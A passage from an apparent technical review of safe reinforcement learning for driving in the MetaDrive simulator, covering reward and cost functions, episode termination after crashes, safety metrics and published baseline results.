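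MetaDrive can provide camera images instead, but Li and colleagues found that agents learned faster from the list of numbers than from first-person images or a top-down map. They also chose fast simulation over realistic images, and MetaDrive can run at 300 frames per second with ten rule-based vehicles in the scene.

### Separating training roads from test roads

Each scenario has a seed, and researchers separate training scenarios from test scenarios by using different ranges of seeds. In MetaDrive's example, the training set has 1,000 scenarios with seeds 1000 to 1999, and the test set has 200 with seeds 0 to 199. The example also randomises the width and number of lanes and the model of the agent's car. In a sample of 50 training maps, the roads had two or three lanes and 50 different lane widths, and the agent drove five car models. The same method works for the safe-exploration environment,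 where researchers can use it to measure collision costs on unfamiliar roads.

The split between training and test scenarios is easy to get wrong. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) describes a case in which the software divided the requested seed by the number of scenarios and used the remainder to choose the scenario. With a pool of 100 scenarios, the supposedly unseen seeds 10,000 to 10,019 became scenarios 0 to 19, which were in the training set. Both methods had a catastrophe rate of about 40%, so the new method appeared to add nothing. After the pool grew to 10,000 scenarios, a gap between the two methods appeared.

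However, the larger pool may not have solved the problem. By the formula in *Seeing Before Colliding*, the test still used the first 20 scenarios, because dividing 10,000 to 10,019 by 10,000 also leaves remainders of 0 to 19. These scenarios were new to the agent only if it had not seen them in training. Tetteh and Fleming report overlapping scenarios in their own MetaDrive experiments and treat all their results in the simulator as estimates of performance on scenarios like those in training.

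Two runs with the same seed may differ. Tetteh and Fleming found that the simulator draws the traffic independently of the scenario at each reset, so one agent may get a quiet road and another a busy one on the same map. They also warn that leftover state can change the results if the simulator stays open between episodes. They kept the traffic random during training for variety, but in their final tests they fixed it and created a new simulator for every episode. PGDrive already had an option that tied the traffic to the map's seed.

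### The reward, and what happens to it in a crash

The reward at step t has three parts:

$$R_t = c_1\,(d_t-d_{t-1}) + c_2\,\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}} + R_{\text{term}} .$$

Here d is the car's position along its lane in metres, v is its speed, and the maximum speed is 80 km/h. The weights are c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.1. The last term applies only at the final step, where it is +10 or −5 and replaces the other two.

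On a straight lane, driving faster does not increase the total speed bonus over a given distance, because the car gets a larger bonus at each step but takes fewer steps. Each step covers 0.1 seconds of simulated time (five physics updates of 0.02 seconds). A car travelling at 36 km/h moves 1 metre per step and earns a reward of 1 + 0.045 = 1.045. At 72 km/h, it moves 2 metres per step and earns 2 + 0.09 = 2.09, which is also 1.045 per metre.

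The pressure to hurry comes instead from the time limit and the discounting of later rewards. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the arrival bonus of 10 is worth about 3.7 to an agent 100 steps from its destination and 1.3 to one 200 steps away. An agent that slows down for an obstacle therefore loses some discounted reward, even if its undiscounted total stays the same.

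By default, the car also does not have to stay near the middle of its lane to earn the full reward. MetaDrive has an optional factor that multiplies the progress reward by 1 at the centre of the lane and by 0 at its edge. With this option on, a car 0.875 metres off centre in a lane 3.5 metres wide would earn half the usual progress reward. According to a comment in the code, an agent trained without this factor may learn to overtake but fail to keep its lane.

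A crash does not end the episode in the safe-exploration environment, but the formula that Li and colleagues give applies the −5 crash penalty only when the episode ends. Read literally, the formula does not penalize hitting a cone and driving on. The collision would then affect only the cost, as in Safety Gym, apart from any progress the car lost through the impact.

The reward function in MetaDrive's documentation first calculates the reward for progress and speed. It then checks for arrival, leaving the road, a vehicle crash, an object crash and contact with the sidewalk, in that order, and the first event it finds replaces the reward for that step. It does not check whether the episode is about to end, so with the documented default penalties an agent receives −5 at every step on which the crash flag is on, even if it keeps driving.

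An agent trained with these penalties learns to avoid collisions from the reward alone, so it is not really a baseline without safety information. A Lagrangian method would penalise each collision twice, once in the reward and again through the multiplier. Setting the crash penalty to zero does not fully separate the reward from the cost, because the code would then replace the reward for that step with zero, including what the car earned for progress and speed.

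### What incurs a cost

MetaDrive's documented cost function checks, in order, whether the car has left the road, hit a vehicle, or hit an object. It assigns only the cost of the first event that applies, or zero if none does. Each of these costs is 1 by default, so the cost per step is at most 1, as in Safety Gym.

The order of the checks matters only if a researcher gives the events different costs. For example, if a vehicle crash costs 10 and leaving the road costs 1, a car that does both in the same step incurs a cost of 1, because the function checks the road first.

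Li and colleagues' paper adds 1 to the cost at every time step for each collision with a vehicle, obstacle, sidewalk or building, and does not list leaving the road. The documented code has a cost for leaving the road but none for sidewalks or buildings. Later papers also differ. *SafeDreamer* (2023) defines the cost as 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, which agrees with the code. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) mentions only collisions, with objects such as vehicles, cones, roadblocks and warning signs.

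Leaving the road normally ends the episode, so counting it adds at most 1 to the episode's cost, but Li and colleagues set the cost limit at only 1. Under the documented code, a car that drives straight off the road in every episode has a mean cost of exactly 1, so it meets the limit without ever reaching its destination. If only collisions counted, its cost could be zero. Cost figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers counted the same events.

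Copying code from MetaDrive's documentation can cause another problem. An example in *Environments* places a cone in front of the car and checks that the collision appears in the cost, but it gives the cost of hitting an object the wrong sign, setting it to −5 instead of the default +1. A constrained learner tries to keep the total cost low, so with this setting, hitting cones would help it meet the limit.

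### What ends an episode

The safe-exploration environment lets the car drive on after hitting a vehicle or an obstacle, mainly because ending episodes so often would make training too hard in such dangerous scenes. Several other events still end the episode. The table shows how the documented code handles each event when it is the only one on that step, using the ordinary environment's default reward penalties.

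| Event | Reward for the step | Cost | Effect on the episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +10 | 0 | Terminates |
| Leaving the road | −5 | 1 | Terminates |
| Hitting a vehicle | −5 | 1 | Continues |
| Hitting an obstacle | −5 | 1 | Continues |
| Touching the sidewalk | A penalty with no listed default | 0 | Continues |
| Hitting a building | Progress and speed as usual | 0 | Terminates |
| Reaching the time limit | Progress and speed as usual | 0 | Truncates |

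The row for buildings looks odd because the agent can crash into one without any cost or penalty. This probably makes little difference, since a car on a generated road would normally have to leave the road to reach a building. The documentation's example of a building crash is a toll booth in a separate multi-agent environment.

MetaDrive reports termination and truncation to the learning algorithm with separate flags. Researchers can configure it to set both flags when an episode reaches the time limit, but the documentation discourages this.

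### Settings the documentation leaves open

The documentation does not establish the safe-exploration environment's default obstacle density or time limit, or whether it sets the crash penalties in the reward to zero. MetaDrive's *Configuration* lists the settings common to all environments, which each environment can override, and refers readers to the source code for the rest. MetaDrive's *Environments* states that the safe-exploration environment differs from the ordinary one only in accident_prob, which would leave the crash penalties at 5. However, the same page gives the two environments different settings for ending an episode after a crash, so the penalties may also differ.

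The time limit also depends on the version. Li and colleagues used 1,500 steps, or 150 seconds of driving. For the ordinary environment, the documentation's logs show no limit in version 0.4.2.3 and a limit of 1,000 steps in version 0.4.3. The limit affects both the number of arrivals and the total cost. At the paper's cost of 1 per time step, a car that gets stuck against a barrier at step 41 and stays there would accumulate 1,460 by step 1,500, but only 960 by step 1,000.

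The default number of scenarios also differs between sources. *Seeing Before Colliding* gives 100, while the documentation lists 1 for the ordinary environment. The 100 may come from the safe-exploration environment's own settings. A researcher can check by printing the full configuration of the installed version, and a published result is hard to reproduce without that configuration.

### One episode with a cone

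Suppose, for example, that the destination is 100 metres away along a straight lane and the car drives at a steady 36 km/h, or 1 metre per step. At step 41 it clips a cone. The crash flag stays on for three steps, but the cone does not slow the car, which arrives at step 100. With a crash penalty of 5 and the default costs, the documented code returns the following values.

| Steps | Reward per step | Cost per step | Object crash flag | Terminated | Truncated |
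|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | 1.045 | 0 | False | False | False |
| 41–43 | −5 | 1 | True | False | False |
| 44–99 | 1.045 | 0 | False | False | False |
| 100 | +10 | 0 | False | True | False |

The total reward is 41.8 − 15 + 58.52 + 10 = 95.32, and the total cost is 3. Without the cone, the episode would have earned about 113.46 with no cost. With a crash penalty of zero, the total reward would be 110.32, because the car would lose only the progress and speed reward from the three contact steps. Under the paper's formula, the total reward would be 113.46 with or without the collision. The collision adds a cost of 3 in each version, but the reward incentive to avoid the cone ranges from about 18 points to none.

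Those three steps last 0.3 seconds and involve one cone, but MetaDrive, like Safety Gym, counts cost per step rather than per accident. The cost function reads a crash flag set elsewhere in the software, and the documentation does not explain how long the flag stays on after an impact. The documentation suggests that researchers add their own entries to the step information, such as the type of object the car hit, which they could use to count separate accidents.

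In the ordinary driving environment, the same contact would have ended the episode at step 41, with a total reward of 36.8 and a cost of 1, and the car would not have driven the remaining 59 metres.

### What the scenes leave out

Li and colleagues acknowledge that their generated scenes contain no pedestrians or cyclists, so a low collision cost in the original environment does not show how the agent would behave around them. MetaDrive's images are also less realistic than those of simulators such as CARLA, which matters mainly for agents that drive from camera images. Li and colleagues left a systematic way to describe and generate rare situations, such as near-accidents, for later work.

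They also warn that an agent trained in MetaDrive could cause accidents in a real vehicle. In one experiment, they trained agents on generated roads and tested them in scenes reconstructed from Waymo's recordings of real traffic. Training on a larger variety of generated roads improved driving on new generated roads but did not help in the real scenes. Agents succeeded more often there when real scenes made up a larger share of a training set of fixed size. The experiment measured arrivals and did not use the safe-exploration task, but it gives little reason to expect that low collision costs on generated roads will carry over to real ones.

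Current versions of MetaDrive can detect collisions with people, and the documentation lists a default cost of 1 for these collisions. However, the documented cost function for the ordinary environment checks only whether the car has left the road or hit a vehicle or object. If the safe-exploration environment uses that function unchanged, a researcher who adds pedestrians would also need to add a check for hitting them. Otherwise, the car could hit a person without incurring a cost.

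## Ending the episode at a crash or letting the car drive on

MetaDrive's ordinary environment ends the episode when the car hits a vehicle or an obstacle, while its safe-exploration environment lets the car drive on. This setting affects how much the agent loses by crashing, what it can learn afterwards, and how readers should interpret a published cost figure.

### One crash under both rules

Suppose a car travelling at 36 km/h, or 1 metre per step, hits a cone 200 metres from its destination. If the crash ends the episode, the learning algorithm counts all later reward as zero. The agent receives the crash penalty of 5 and also loses the 200 points it would have earned for progress and the 10 for arriving, a total of 215, excluding the small speed bonus. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Li and colleagues used, the lost future reward falls from 210 to about 88, so the crash reduces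 the agent's discounted return by about 93.

If the car drives on and touches the cone for three steps, a Lagrangian method subtracts the multiplier from the agent's reward three times. At a multiplier of 2.38, which the earlier example reached after a hundred updates, the total penalty is about 7 points. The table repeats the calculation for crashes closer to the destination.

| Distance left | Loss if the episode ends | The same loss, discounted | Loss if the car drives on |
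|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 215 | 93 | 7 |
| 100 m | 115 | 72 | 7 |
| 20 m | 35 | 31 | 7 |

The last column includes only the multiplier. If the reward also includes MetaDrive's default crash penalty at every contact step, the three steps would subtract about 18 more points, again regardless of where the crash happens.

Termination therefore works as a hidden penalty that depends on position. The penalty is 215 for one cone and 35 for another, although nobody chose those values and hitting a cone near the destination is no less dangerous than hitting one near the start. Suppose an agent gains 5 points by squeezing past an obstacle instead of slowing down. At 200 metres from the destination, the risk is worth taking only if the chance of a crash is below about 5%, but at 20 metres it is worth taking up to about 16%. If the car drives on after a crash and the multiplier is 2.38, the risk is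 worth taking up to 70% anywhere on the route, so driving on gives a consistent penalty but not necessarily a strong one. To match the discounted loss from termination, the multiplier would have to be about 31 at 200 metres and 10 at 20 metres.

The hidden penalty also depends on how well the agent drives. When a crash ends the episode, a beginner that would have run off the road 15 metres later loses only 15 points of progress and avoids the 5-point penalty for leaving the road. As the agent improves, it loses more future reward with each crash, so the penalty grows automatically. A Lagrangian multiplier can also start small and grow, but it responds to measured cost, and a designer can set the target for that cost.

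Ending the episode at the first step in collision would also make MetaDrive's cost limit of 1 meaningless. No episode could have a cost above 1, so the mean cost could not exceed the limit. Even an agent that crashed every time would satisfy the constraint, and its multiplier would never rise above zero. A researcher who wanted to end episodes at crashes would need a limit below 1, which would cap the share of episodes that end in a crash.

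### What the agent learns after a crash

An agent whose episodes end at the first contact never practises recovery, such as steering back into its lane after clipping a cone or stopping safely after a bump from behind. It also sees less of the road. MetaDrive's example map of five curves had 12 objects at an obstacle setting of 0.1. If an agent early in training had to pass all 12, with an even chance of hitting each one, it would reach the end about once in 4,000 attempts. With a 90% chance of avoiding each object, it would still fail in more than 70% of attempts, and most of its experience would come from the first part of the route.

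The MetaDrive paper gives this difficulty as a reason for letting the car continue. But a car that drives on can crash repeatedly or get stuck. The car in the earlier example, stuck against a barrier from step 41 to step 1,500, would spend 97% of the episode in contact, and the agent would learn little after the first few of those 1,460 steps.

Stuck cars also distort the multiplier. Li and colleagues trained PPO on batches of 8,000 steps. Suppose one batch contains the stuck car, with its cost of 1,460, and 32 clean episodes of about 200 steps each. The mean cost is then 1,460 divided by 33, or about 44, and with their step size of 0.01 the multiplier rises by about 0.43. That is 18 times the rise of 0.024 in the earlier example, where each agent spent a few steps in collision and the mean cost was 3.38.

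Under this rule, a car can also keep driving after a crash that would disable a real one. The documented reward, cost and termination functions do not track damage, so a car that has just hit a broken-down vehicle at 80 km/h may continue to its destination and collect the full arrival bonus. Success rates in the safe-exploration environment can therefore include such trips, and a researcher who wants to exclude them should also report the share of episodes that reach the destination without any contact.

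### When ending the episode becomes attractive

Ending the episode at a crash discourages crashes only if the agent expects to gain more reward by driving on. If the expected future reward is negative, the agent can avoid it by crashing.

This can happen in MetaDrive even when collisions do not end the episode, because leaving the road still does. Under the documented default penalties, a car wedged against a barrier receives −5 at every step. Discounted at 0.99, a long run of such steps is worth about −500, while driving off the road incurs −5 only once. A stuck car that can reach the edge of the road therefore gets a higher return by driving off. A Lagrangian penalty strengthens this incentive, since the agent would incur the multiplier once for leaving the road instead of at every step of contact. Researchers could check for this behaviour by counting how often cars leave the road soon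 after a collision.

One remedy is to keep the ordinary driving reward from becoming negative. In MetaDrive's environment for recorded real-world scenes, the agent loses reward for drifting from the recorded path and for pointing the wrong way. By default, MetaDrive raises any negative total from these terms to zero before applying crash penalties, and the documentation recommends this setting for stabilising training. The setting does not help a car that is stuck in contact, because MetaDrive applies the crash penalty after raising the total to zero.

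Comparing the total reward of different outcomes, as in these examples, is a quick way to find such errors before training. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) developed eight simple checks for flaws in reward functions and applied them to published work on driving.

### The case for stopping at a violation

In *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue for ending the episode when the agent breaks a constraint. They observe that people usually stop when they meet danger, and rarely learn by carrying on through it. An ideal policy never breaks its constraints, so in their view an agent does not need to learn what to do after breaking them. Peng and Zhou, who co-wrote the paper, also worked on MetaDrive, whose safe-exploration environment lets the episode continue after a collision.

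Their method turns a constrained problem into an ordinary one, called an early-terminated Markov decision process. The environment keeps a running total of the cost so far, written b, and compares it with the cost limit d:

$$r'_t=\begin{cases} r_t & \text{while } b_t\le d,\\ r_e & \text{once } b_t>d.\end{cases}$$

When the total cost exceeds the limit, the episode ends and the agent receives the termination reward r_e. Any standard learning algorithm can therefore work on the problem without adjusting a Lagrange multiplier.

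Sun and colleagues prove that if r_e is low enough, the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy for the constrained one. A policy that stays within the limit never triggers termination, so it earns the same reward in both problems. A policy that breaks the limit earns r_e plus its reward up to the violation, and a low enough r_e makes that total worse than the best safe policy's reward.

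How low the termination reward must be depends on the task. For example, a careful car might cover 250 metres before time runs out, while a hasty one covers 290 metres before its first collision. With a limit of zero and one point per metre, the termination reward must be below −40 for the careful car to score higher. MetaDrive's crash penalty of 5 would leave the hasty car ahead by 35 points.

If some crashes are unavoidable, a very low termination reward can discourage the agent from driving at all. The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is not true of random traffic. Suppose one trip in ten ends in a crash that no policy could prevent, and a completed trip earns 210 points. With a termination reward of −2,500, the average trip scores below zero, so the agent does better by never setting off. A constraint on average cost could allow for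 these crashes, but the early-terminated version applies its limit to each episode separately.

Sun and colleagues also argue that termination saves experience, because the agent does not have to explore the unsafe part of the world. They measure the saving by regret, the total reward an agent misses by not following the best policy from the beginning. For problems with a finite number of states, the ratio between the worst-case regret of a method for the constrained problem and that of a suitable method with termination is at least

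$$\frac{|S|}{|S|-|S_c|+1},$$

where |S| is the number of states and |S_c| the number of unsafe ones. If half of 1,000 states are unsafe, the ratio is about 2. If ten are, it is about 1.01.

This theorem assumes that an agent can never leave the unsafe states once it enters them. That may be true of lava in a maze, and it is true of a walking robot that has fallen and cannot get up. But a car can clip a cone and return to its lane, so the theorem gives little support for ending the episode at the minor collisions after which MetaDrive lets the car drive on.

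### How well early termination worked

Sun and colleagues found that ordinary algorithms struggled with early termination because the agent explored too little of the environment, a problem they called limited state visitation. In a square maze with lava, a randomly moving agent that stopped at its first contact with the lava visited a much smaller area than one that could cross it. To address this, they used a network with a short memory, which summarises the agent's most recent states, actions and rewards and passes the summary to the policy. They combined it with TD3, which, like SAC, learns from stored experience.

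In one test, the agent started in the centre of a maze 16 units wide and had 32 steps to reach a target at the edge. It lost 0.1 points per step until it reached the target. On the easy maze, the combined method succeeded in 10 of 10 runs, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier in 3, CPO in 4, and plain TD3 in 2. On the hard maze, the combined method succeeded in 8 of 10 runs, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier in 1, CPO in 0, and plain TD3 in 2.

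The maze also shows why r_e matters. An agent that wanders for all 32 steps without finding the target scores −3.2. If stepping into lava ended the episode without a further penalty, an agent that did not know the way would score higher by stepping in early.

Sun and colleagues then tried three tasks with a cost limit above zero, including Safety Gym's level-1 Goal task with Point and with Car. They ended the episode at the first unsafe step, although the limits were 25 for Point and 50 for Car. Of the methods they compared, theirs best combined high reward with low cost. For Car, stopping at the first unsafe step gave higher reward and lower cost than a version in which the agent could see its remaining cost allowance and continue until it ran out.

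These comparisons do not isolate the effect of termination, because the method also uses stored experience and a memory network, while CPO and PPO learn only from fresh episodes. The clearest evidence for termination itself comes from walking robots. When episodes ended at a fall, TD3 learned to walk with or without the memory network, but neither version learned when episodes continued. However, the constraint against falling hardly conflicts with the reward, since a robot that has fallen cannot run. Sun and colleagues call such a constraint loose, and call a constraint tight if obeying it changes which policy earns the most reward. In MetaDrive, avoiding a solid barrier is closer to a loose constraint, because hitting one usually slows the car, while avoiding a lightweight cone is closer to a tight one.

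Researchers can also choose a rule between these two extremes. The early-terminated process allows some cost before it stops, so a driving version could tolerate brief contact and end the episode after, for example, ten steps in collision. This would remove most of the wasted experience from a car stuck against a barrier. MetaDrive also has separate switches for ending episodes after hitting a vehicle and after hitting an obstacle, so a researcher could end the episode when the agent hits another car but let it drive on after hitting a cone.

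### A direct comparison on pavements

In *MetaUrban*, Wu, He and colleagues (2024) tested both approaches in one simulator. The simulator generates city blocks with pavements, street furniture and pedestrians, and its agents are small vehicles such as delivery robots and electric wheelchairs. According to its documentation, a collision normally reduces the reward by 1 point per contact step and does not end the episode.

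Wu and colleagues trained a wheeled delivery robot on 12,800 generated scenes. They tested it on 1,000 more from the same generator and on 100 unseen scenes with different objects and layouts. The routes averaged 410 metres. In the point navigation task, the robot had to reach a target among stationary objects. The social navigation task added moving pedestrians and vehicles, with a penalty for coming within 0.2 metres of them. Wu and colleagues compared methods including plain PPO, PPO with a Lagrangian multiplier, and PPO-ET, an early-terminated version for which they cite Sun and colleagues. Each cell below gives the success rate and then the cost.

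| Method | Point navigation, test | Point navigation, unseen | Social navigation, test | Social navigation, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 66%, 0.51 | 49%, 0.78 | 34%, 0.66 | 24%, 0.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 60%, 0.41 | 60%, 0.53 | 17%, 0.33 | 8%, 0.50 |
| PPO-ET | 57%, 0.47 | 53%, 0.65 | 5%, 0.26 | 2%, 0.62 |

Among stationary objects, the Lagrangian version had a higher success rate and a lower cost than PPO-ET. With moving pedestrians, PPO-ET had the lowest cost on the test scenes, but the robot reached its destination in only one in twenty episodes, and a robot can avoid cost by hardly moving. On the unseen scenes, PPO-ET had the highest cost and the lowest success rate of the three.

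Wu and colleagues conclude that the safe methods greatly improved safety at the expense of success, but their results varied by task. On unseen scenes, both safe methods raised success and lowered cost in point navigation. In social navigation, the Lagrangian version lowered cost by only 0.01 and succeeded a third as often as PPO.

PPO-ET's poor result in social navigation is consistent with limited state visitation, since moving pedestrians give the robot more chances to end an episode early. The hidden penalty could also explain it, because that penalty is large on these routes. With the documented weights of 0.5 points per metre and 5 for arrival, a crash 400 metres from the target would forfeit 205 points. The experiment does not directly support either explanation, and PPO-ET lacks the stored experience that Sun and colleagues' full method relied on. The main text also does not state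 whether crashes ended PPO-ET's test episodes. If they did, its cost and success rate would both be lower than if the robot had been allowed to continue. The table therefore favours the Lagrangian method for this robot but does not settle the question for cars.

The developers of these simulators have not settled on one rule either. *MetaDrive* and *MetaUrban* belong to a family of projects called MetaDriverse. *Towards Autonomous Micromobility through Scalable Urban Simulation* (2025) introduced URBAN-SIM, a later platform that is also for small vehicles in cities. MetaDriverse's documentation for URBAN-SIM lists a penalty for episodes that end in a collision.

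### What a cost of 0 or 1 leaves out

If the car drives on after a collision, the total cost can exceed 1, but it is still a poor measure of harm because it counts steps rather than collisions. The software doesn't count people, but even if it did, a car that hit three people for one step each would have the same cost as one that touched a barrier for 0.3 seconds.

A cost of 1 for each step in contact ignores the car's speed. A moving car's energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 80 km/h has 64 times as much as the same car at 10 km/h. If the fast car hits a parked vehicle and bounces clear within one step, while the slow one scrapes along a barrier for two seconds, the fast car's cost is 1 and the slow car's is 20. An agent trained on these costs therefore has more reason to avoid the scrape than the high-speed crash.

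This can affect comparisons between vehicles. When Wu and colleagues limited the delivery robot to 10 km/h, its success rate at intersections rose from 41% to 56%, but its cost also rose slightly, from 1.50 to 1.64. Judged by cost alone, the slower robot was a little more dangerous, although its collisions with pedestrians would have been gentler.

By default, the cost is also the same whether the car hits a cone or an occupied car: 1 in each case. MetaUrban's documented reward function for scenes with stationary objects penalises hitting a person, but the accompanying cost function, like MetaDrive's, doesn't check for this. If MetaUrban's environment with pedestrians uses that cost function unchanged, hitting a pedestrian would lower the reward without adding any cost.

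A designer could make the cost reflect severity. MetaDrive reports the car's speed at every step, and users can replace the cost function with their own, such as (speed / 80 km/h)². The scrape at 10 km/h would then cost 20/64, or about 0.3, and the crash at 80 km/h would cost 1. The function should use the speed just before impact, since the collision slows the car. The relative speed of the two vehicles would be a better measure, because a stationary car hit from behind would otherwise incur no cost.

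Weights for the different objects and people the car might hit are harder to choose, because the designer would have to decide how many cones are as bad as one pedestrian. Separating cost from reward was supposed to avoid such comparisons. The constrained formulation can avoid them by using several cost signals, each with its own limit. A designer could allow an occasional collision with a cone and set a much stricter limit for people. However, the algorithm would then have to learn about the rarest and most serious collisions from very few examples.

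### Counting consecutive unsafe steps

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure called expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which separates long violations from short ones. They argue that a long stay in an unsafe region does more harm than a few brief entries and teaches the agent less about where the boundary lies.

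For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost and divide it by the episode's length. For each batch of episodes collected between updates, they keep only the highest value:

$$\mathrm{MCC}_D=\max_{\tau\in D}\frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}.$$

Here D is the batch, τ is an episode in it, d^max is the longest run in that episode (not the cost limit), and l is the episode's length. EMCC is the average of these values over many batches. Eckel and colleagues report it separately for the beginning, middle and end of training, and in their experiments they average only the worst tenth of batches in each part.

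In a driving episode of 100 steps, one scrape lasting 12 steps gives a value of 0.12. Four separate contacts of three steps each have the same total cost but a value of 0.03.

They tested five algorithms with three seeds each on Circle2D, a simple two-dimensional task of their own, and on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, none of which involves driving. The table shows two comparisons in which the cost rate and EMCC give conflicting results, with Circle2D at its hardest level. In both of the table's tasks, the agent has to avoid unsafe areas while earning reward. WCSAC is a version of SAC that limits the average cost of the worst episodes.

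| Task and algorithm | Cost rate | EMCC, middle of training | EMCC, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle2D, CPO | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| Circle2D, WCSAC | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| PointCircle, TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| PointCircle, SAC-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

On Circle2D, the two algorithms had the same cost rate, but WCSAC's worst violations took up about half an episode. On PointCircle, the SAC version was in unsafe areas about twice as often as the TRPO version, but in much shorter stretches.

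The PointCircle comparison is biased in favour of SAC because TRPO collected 20 episodes per batch and SAC only one, and the highest value among 20 episodes will usually be higher than the value of a single episode. If one episode in ten contained a long violation, 88% of TRPO's batches would include at least one, compared with 10% of SAC's. The Circle2D comparison is more convincing because CPO had lower values than WCSAC even though the same bias worked against CPO, which had ten episodes per batch to WCSAC's one.

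A low EMCC also does not mean that the final policy is safe. CPO finished the Circle2D task with a mean cost of 8.28, above the limit of 5, while WCSAC finished with 0.01. On the level below, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC at the end of training, 0.18, because it took a short route straight through the unsafe area. Its final cost was 9 in episodes of at most 50 steps, and nine consecutive steps out of 50 is 0.18. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

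Their third Safety-Gymnasium task, a hopping robot with a speed limit, is the only one in which episodes can end early, which can make an agent look safe. Early in training, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode than another SAC variant, but its episodes were also much shorter, leaving less time to accumulate cost. Its EMCC, which corrects for early endings by dividing by episode length, was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

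The same division would cause problems in MetaDrive, where arrival ends the episode and routes differ in length. The same three-step contact would count as 0.03 on a 100-step route and 0.01 on a 300-step one. If crashes ended the episode, the longest run would always be a single step, and EMCC would mostly measure how early the car crashed. The undivided number of consecutive contact steps would be easier to interpret for driving. It would distinguish a scrape from a series of knocks, but a one-step impact at 80 km/h would still count as the mildest possible collision.

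## What learning algorithms have scored in driving environments with collision costs

Li and colleagues published the first scores for MetaDrive's safe-exploration environment in the paper that introduced the simulator. They trained each method for 500,000 steps, or about 14 hours of simulated driving, with five random seeds and a cost limit of 1. Agents in later papers reach their destinations more often. But the roads, cost function and cost limit also differ between papers, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the algorithms.

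### MetaDrive's first baselines

Li and colleagues compared five methods that learn by driving with two that learn from recordings, behaviour cloning and conservative Q-learning (CQL). The recordings contained 36,000 steps of human driving with a 97% success rate. Behaviour cloning copies the recorded actions. CQL estimates the future reward of each action and keeps its estimates low for actions not in the recordings.

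The table shows average test results. The last column divides cost by reward. Since a car earns about one point per metre, this is roughly the cost per 100 metres driven.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Success rate | Cost per 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with reward shaping | 327 | 3.38 | 80% | 1.03 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 324 | 1.90 | 71% | 0.59 |
| PPO with reward shaping | 197 | 3.33 | 21% | 1.69 |
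| PPO-Lagrangian | 270 | 1.82 | 48% | 0.68 |
| CPO | 194 | 1.71 | 21% | 0.88 |
| Behaviour cloning | 102 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.98 |
| CQL | 156 | 6.82 | 11% | 4.36 |

All three constrained methods exceeded the cost limit of 1 in testing, and SAC-Lagrangian's cost was almost twice the limit. Behaviour cloning had the lowest cost per episode, mostly because it drove such a short distance, and it reached the destination in only one episode in a hundred. Per point of reward, it incurred about as much cost as SAC with reward shaping, which had the second-highest cost per episode in the table.

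For SAC, replacing reward shaping with a Lagrangian multiplier cut the cost by 44% but lowered the success rate from 80% to 71%. The reward hardly changed despite fewer arrivals, because arriving adds only 10 points to a trip worth more than 300.

For PPO, the same change improved every measure. The cost fell from 3.33 to 1.82 and the success rate more than doubled. This may be because a fixed penalty applies in full from the first step, while a multiplier that starts near zero lets the agent learn to drive first. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

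CPO had the lowest cost of the constrained methods, but its results varied widely between seeds. Its success rate averaged 21% with a spread of 29 percentage points, so at least one run must have done far better than the others. The average over its five seeds is a poor predictor of a single run's result.

### The rise in cost while the agent learns fastest

Li and colleagues also plotted episode cost throughout training. SAC with reward shaping needed the least driving to learn, and its cost peaked when it was learning most efficiently.

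A likely explanation is that an agent must learn to drive before it can hit many obstacles. Early in training, an agent that leaves the road after 30 metres encounters few of them. Once it has learned to accelerate and follow the route, it encounters all of them, but it may not yet know how to steer around them. A fixed penalty of one point per contact step would do little to discourage collisions, since a car travelling at 36 km/h earns that point back in the next metre.

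According to Li and colleagues, SAC-Lagrangian improved its driving while satisfying the constraint. A PID controller set its Lagrange multiplier, so the experiment does not show whether an ordinary Lagrangian update would have prevented the peak.

The peak matters more for safe exploration than the test scores do, because it consists of collisions during learning. The published table leaves it out. Li and colleagues show the curves but give no cost rate for the whole run, so other researchers have no total from their paper to try to beat.

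The short training run particularly disadvantages PPO-Lagrangian. PPO used batches of 8,000 steps, so 500,000 steps allowed only 62 full updates. Even if the mean cost had stayed at 3.38, a Lagrange multiplier starting at zero would have reached only about 1.5, which probably helps explain why the agent was still above the limit.

### Low cost on familiar roads and high cost on new ones

Li and colleagues trained PPO with reward shaping and PPO-Lagrangian on different numbers of maps. With few training maps, both methods had a low cost on those maps but not on new ones.

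An agent trained on the same few roads can memorise where to change lanes on each one without learning to recognise a barrier from its distance readings. Its cost on those roads would be the same with either skill.

This may also help explain why SAC-Lagrangian met the constraint in training but had a cost of 1.90 in testing. Li and colleagues tested their agents on unseen maps, so some of the excess could come from unfamiliar roads. They don't separate this effect from other possible causes, such as a policy that was still changing when training stopped.

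### An early warning for the agent

LSTC, the method in *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, adds a second constraint to PPO-Lagrangian that is intended to take effect before a collision. A separate network estimates whether the car's next five states are all safe under rules about speed, heading and time to collision. Each constraint has its own multiplier. The agent therefore receives a penalty for closing too fast on a barrier while MetaDrive's cost is still zero.

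The experiment used 20 generated maps for training and 20 others for testing, with an accident probability of 0.8 on each block of road. Training runs lasted 10 million steps, twenty times as long as in the original baselines. The table shows the results for LSTC and four simpler methods. TD3-Lag adds a Lagrangian multiplier to TD3.

| Method | Success rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 71% | 15.25 |
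| PPO-Lagrangian | 63% | 2.56 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 27% | 1.57 |
| TD3-Lag | 74% | 9.23 |
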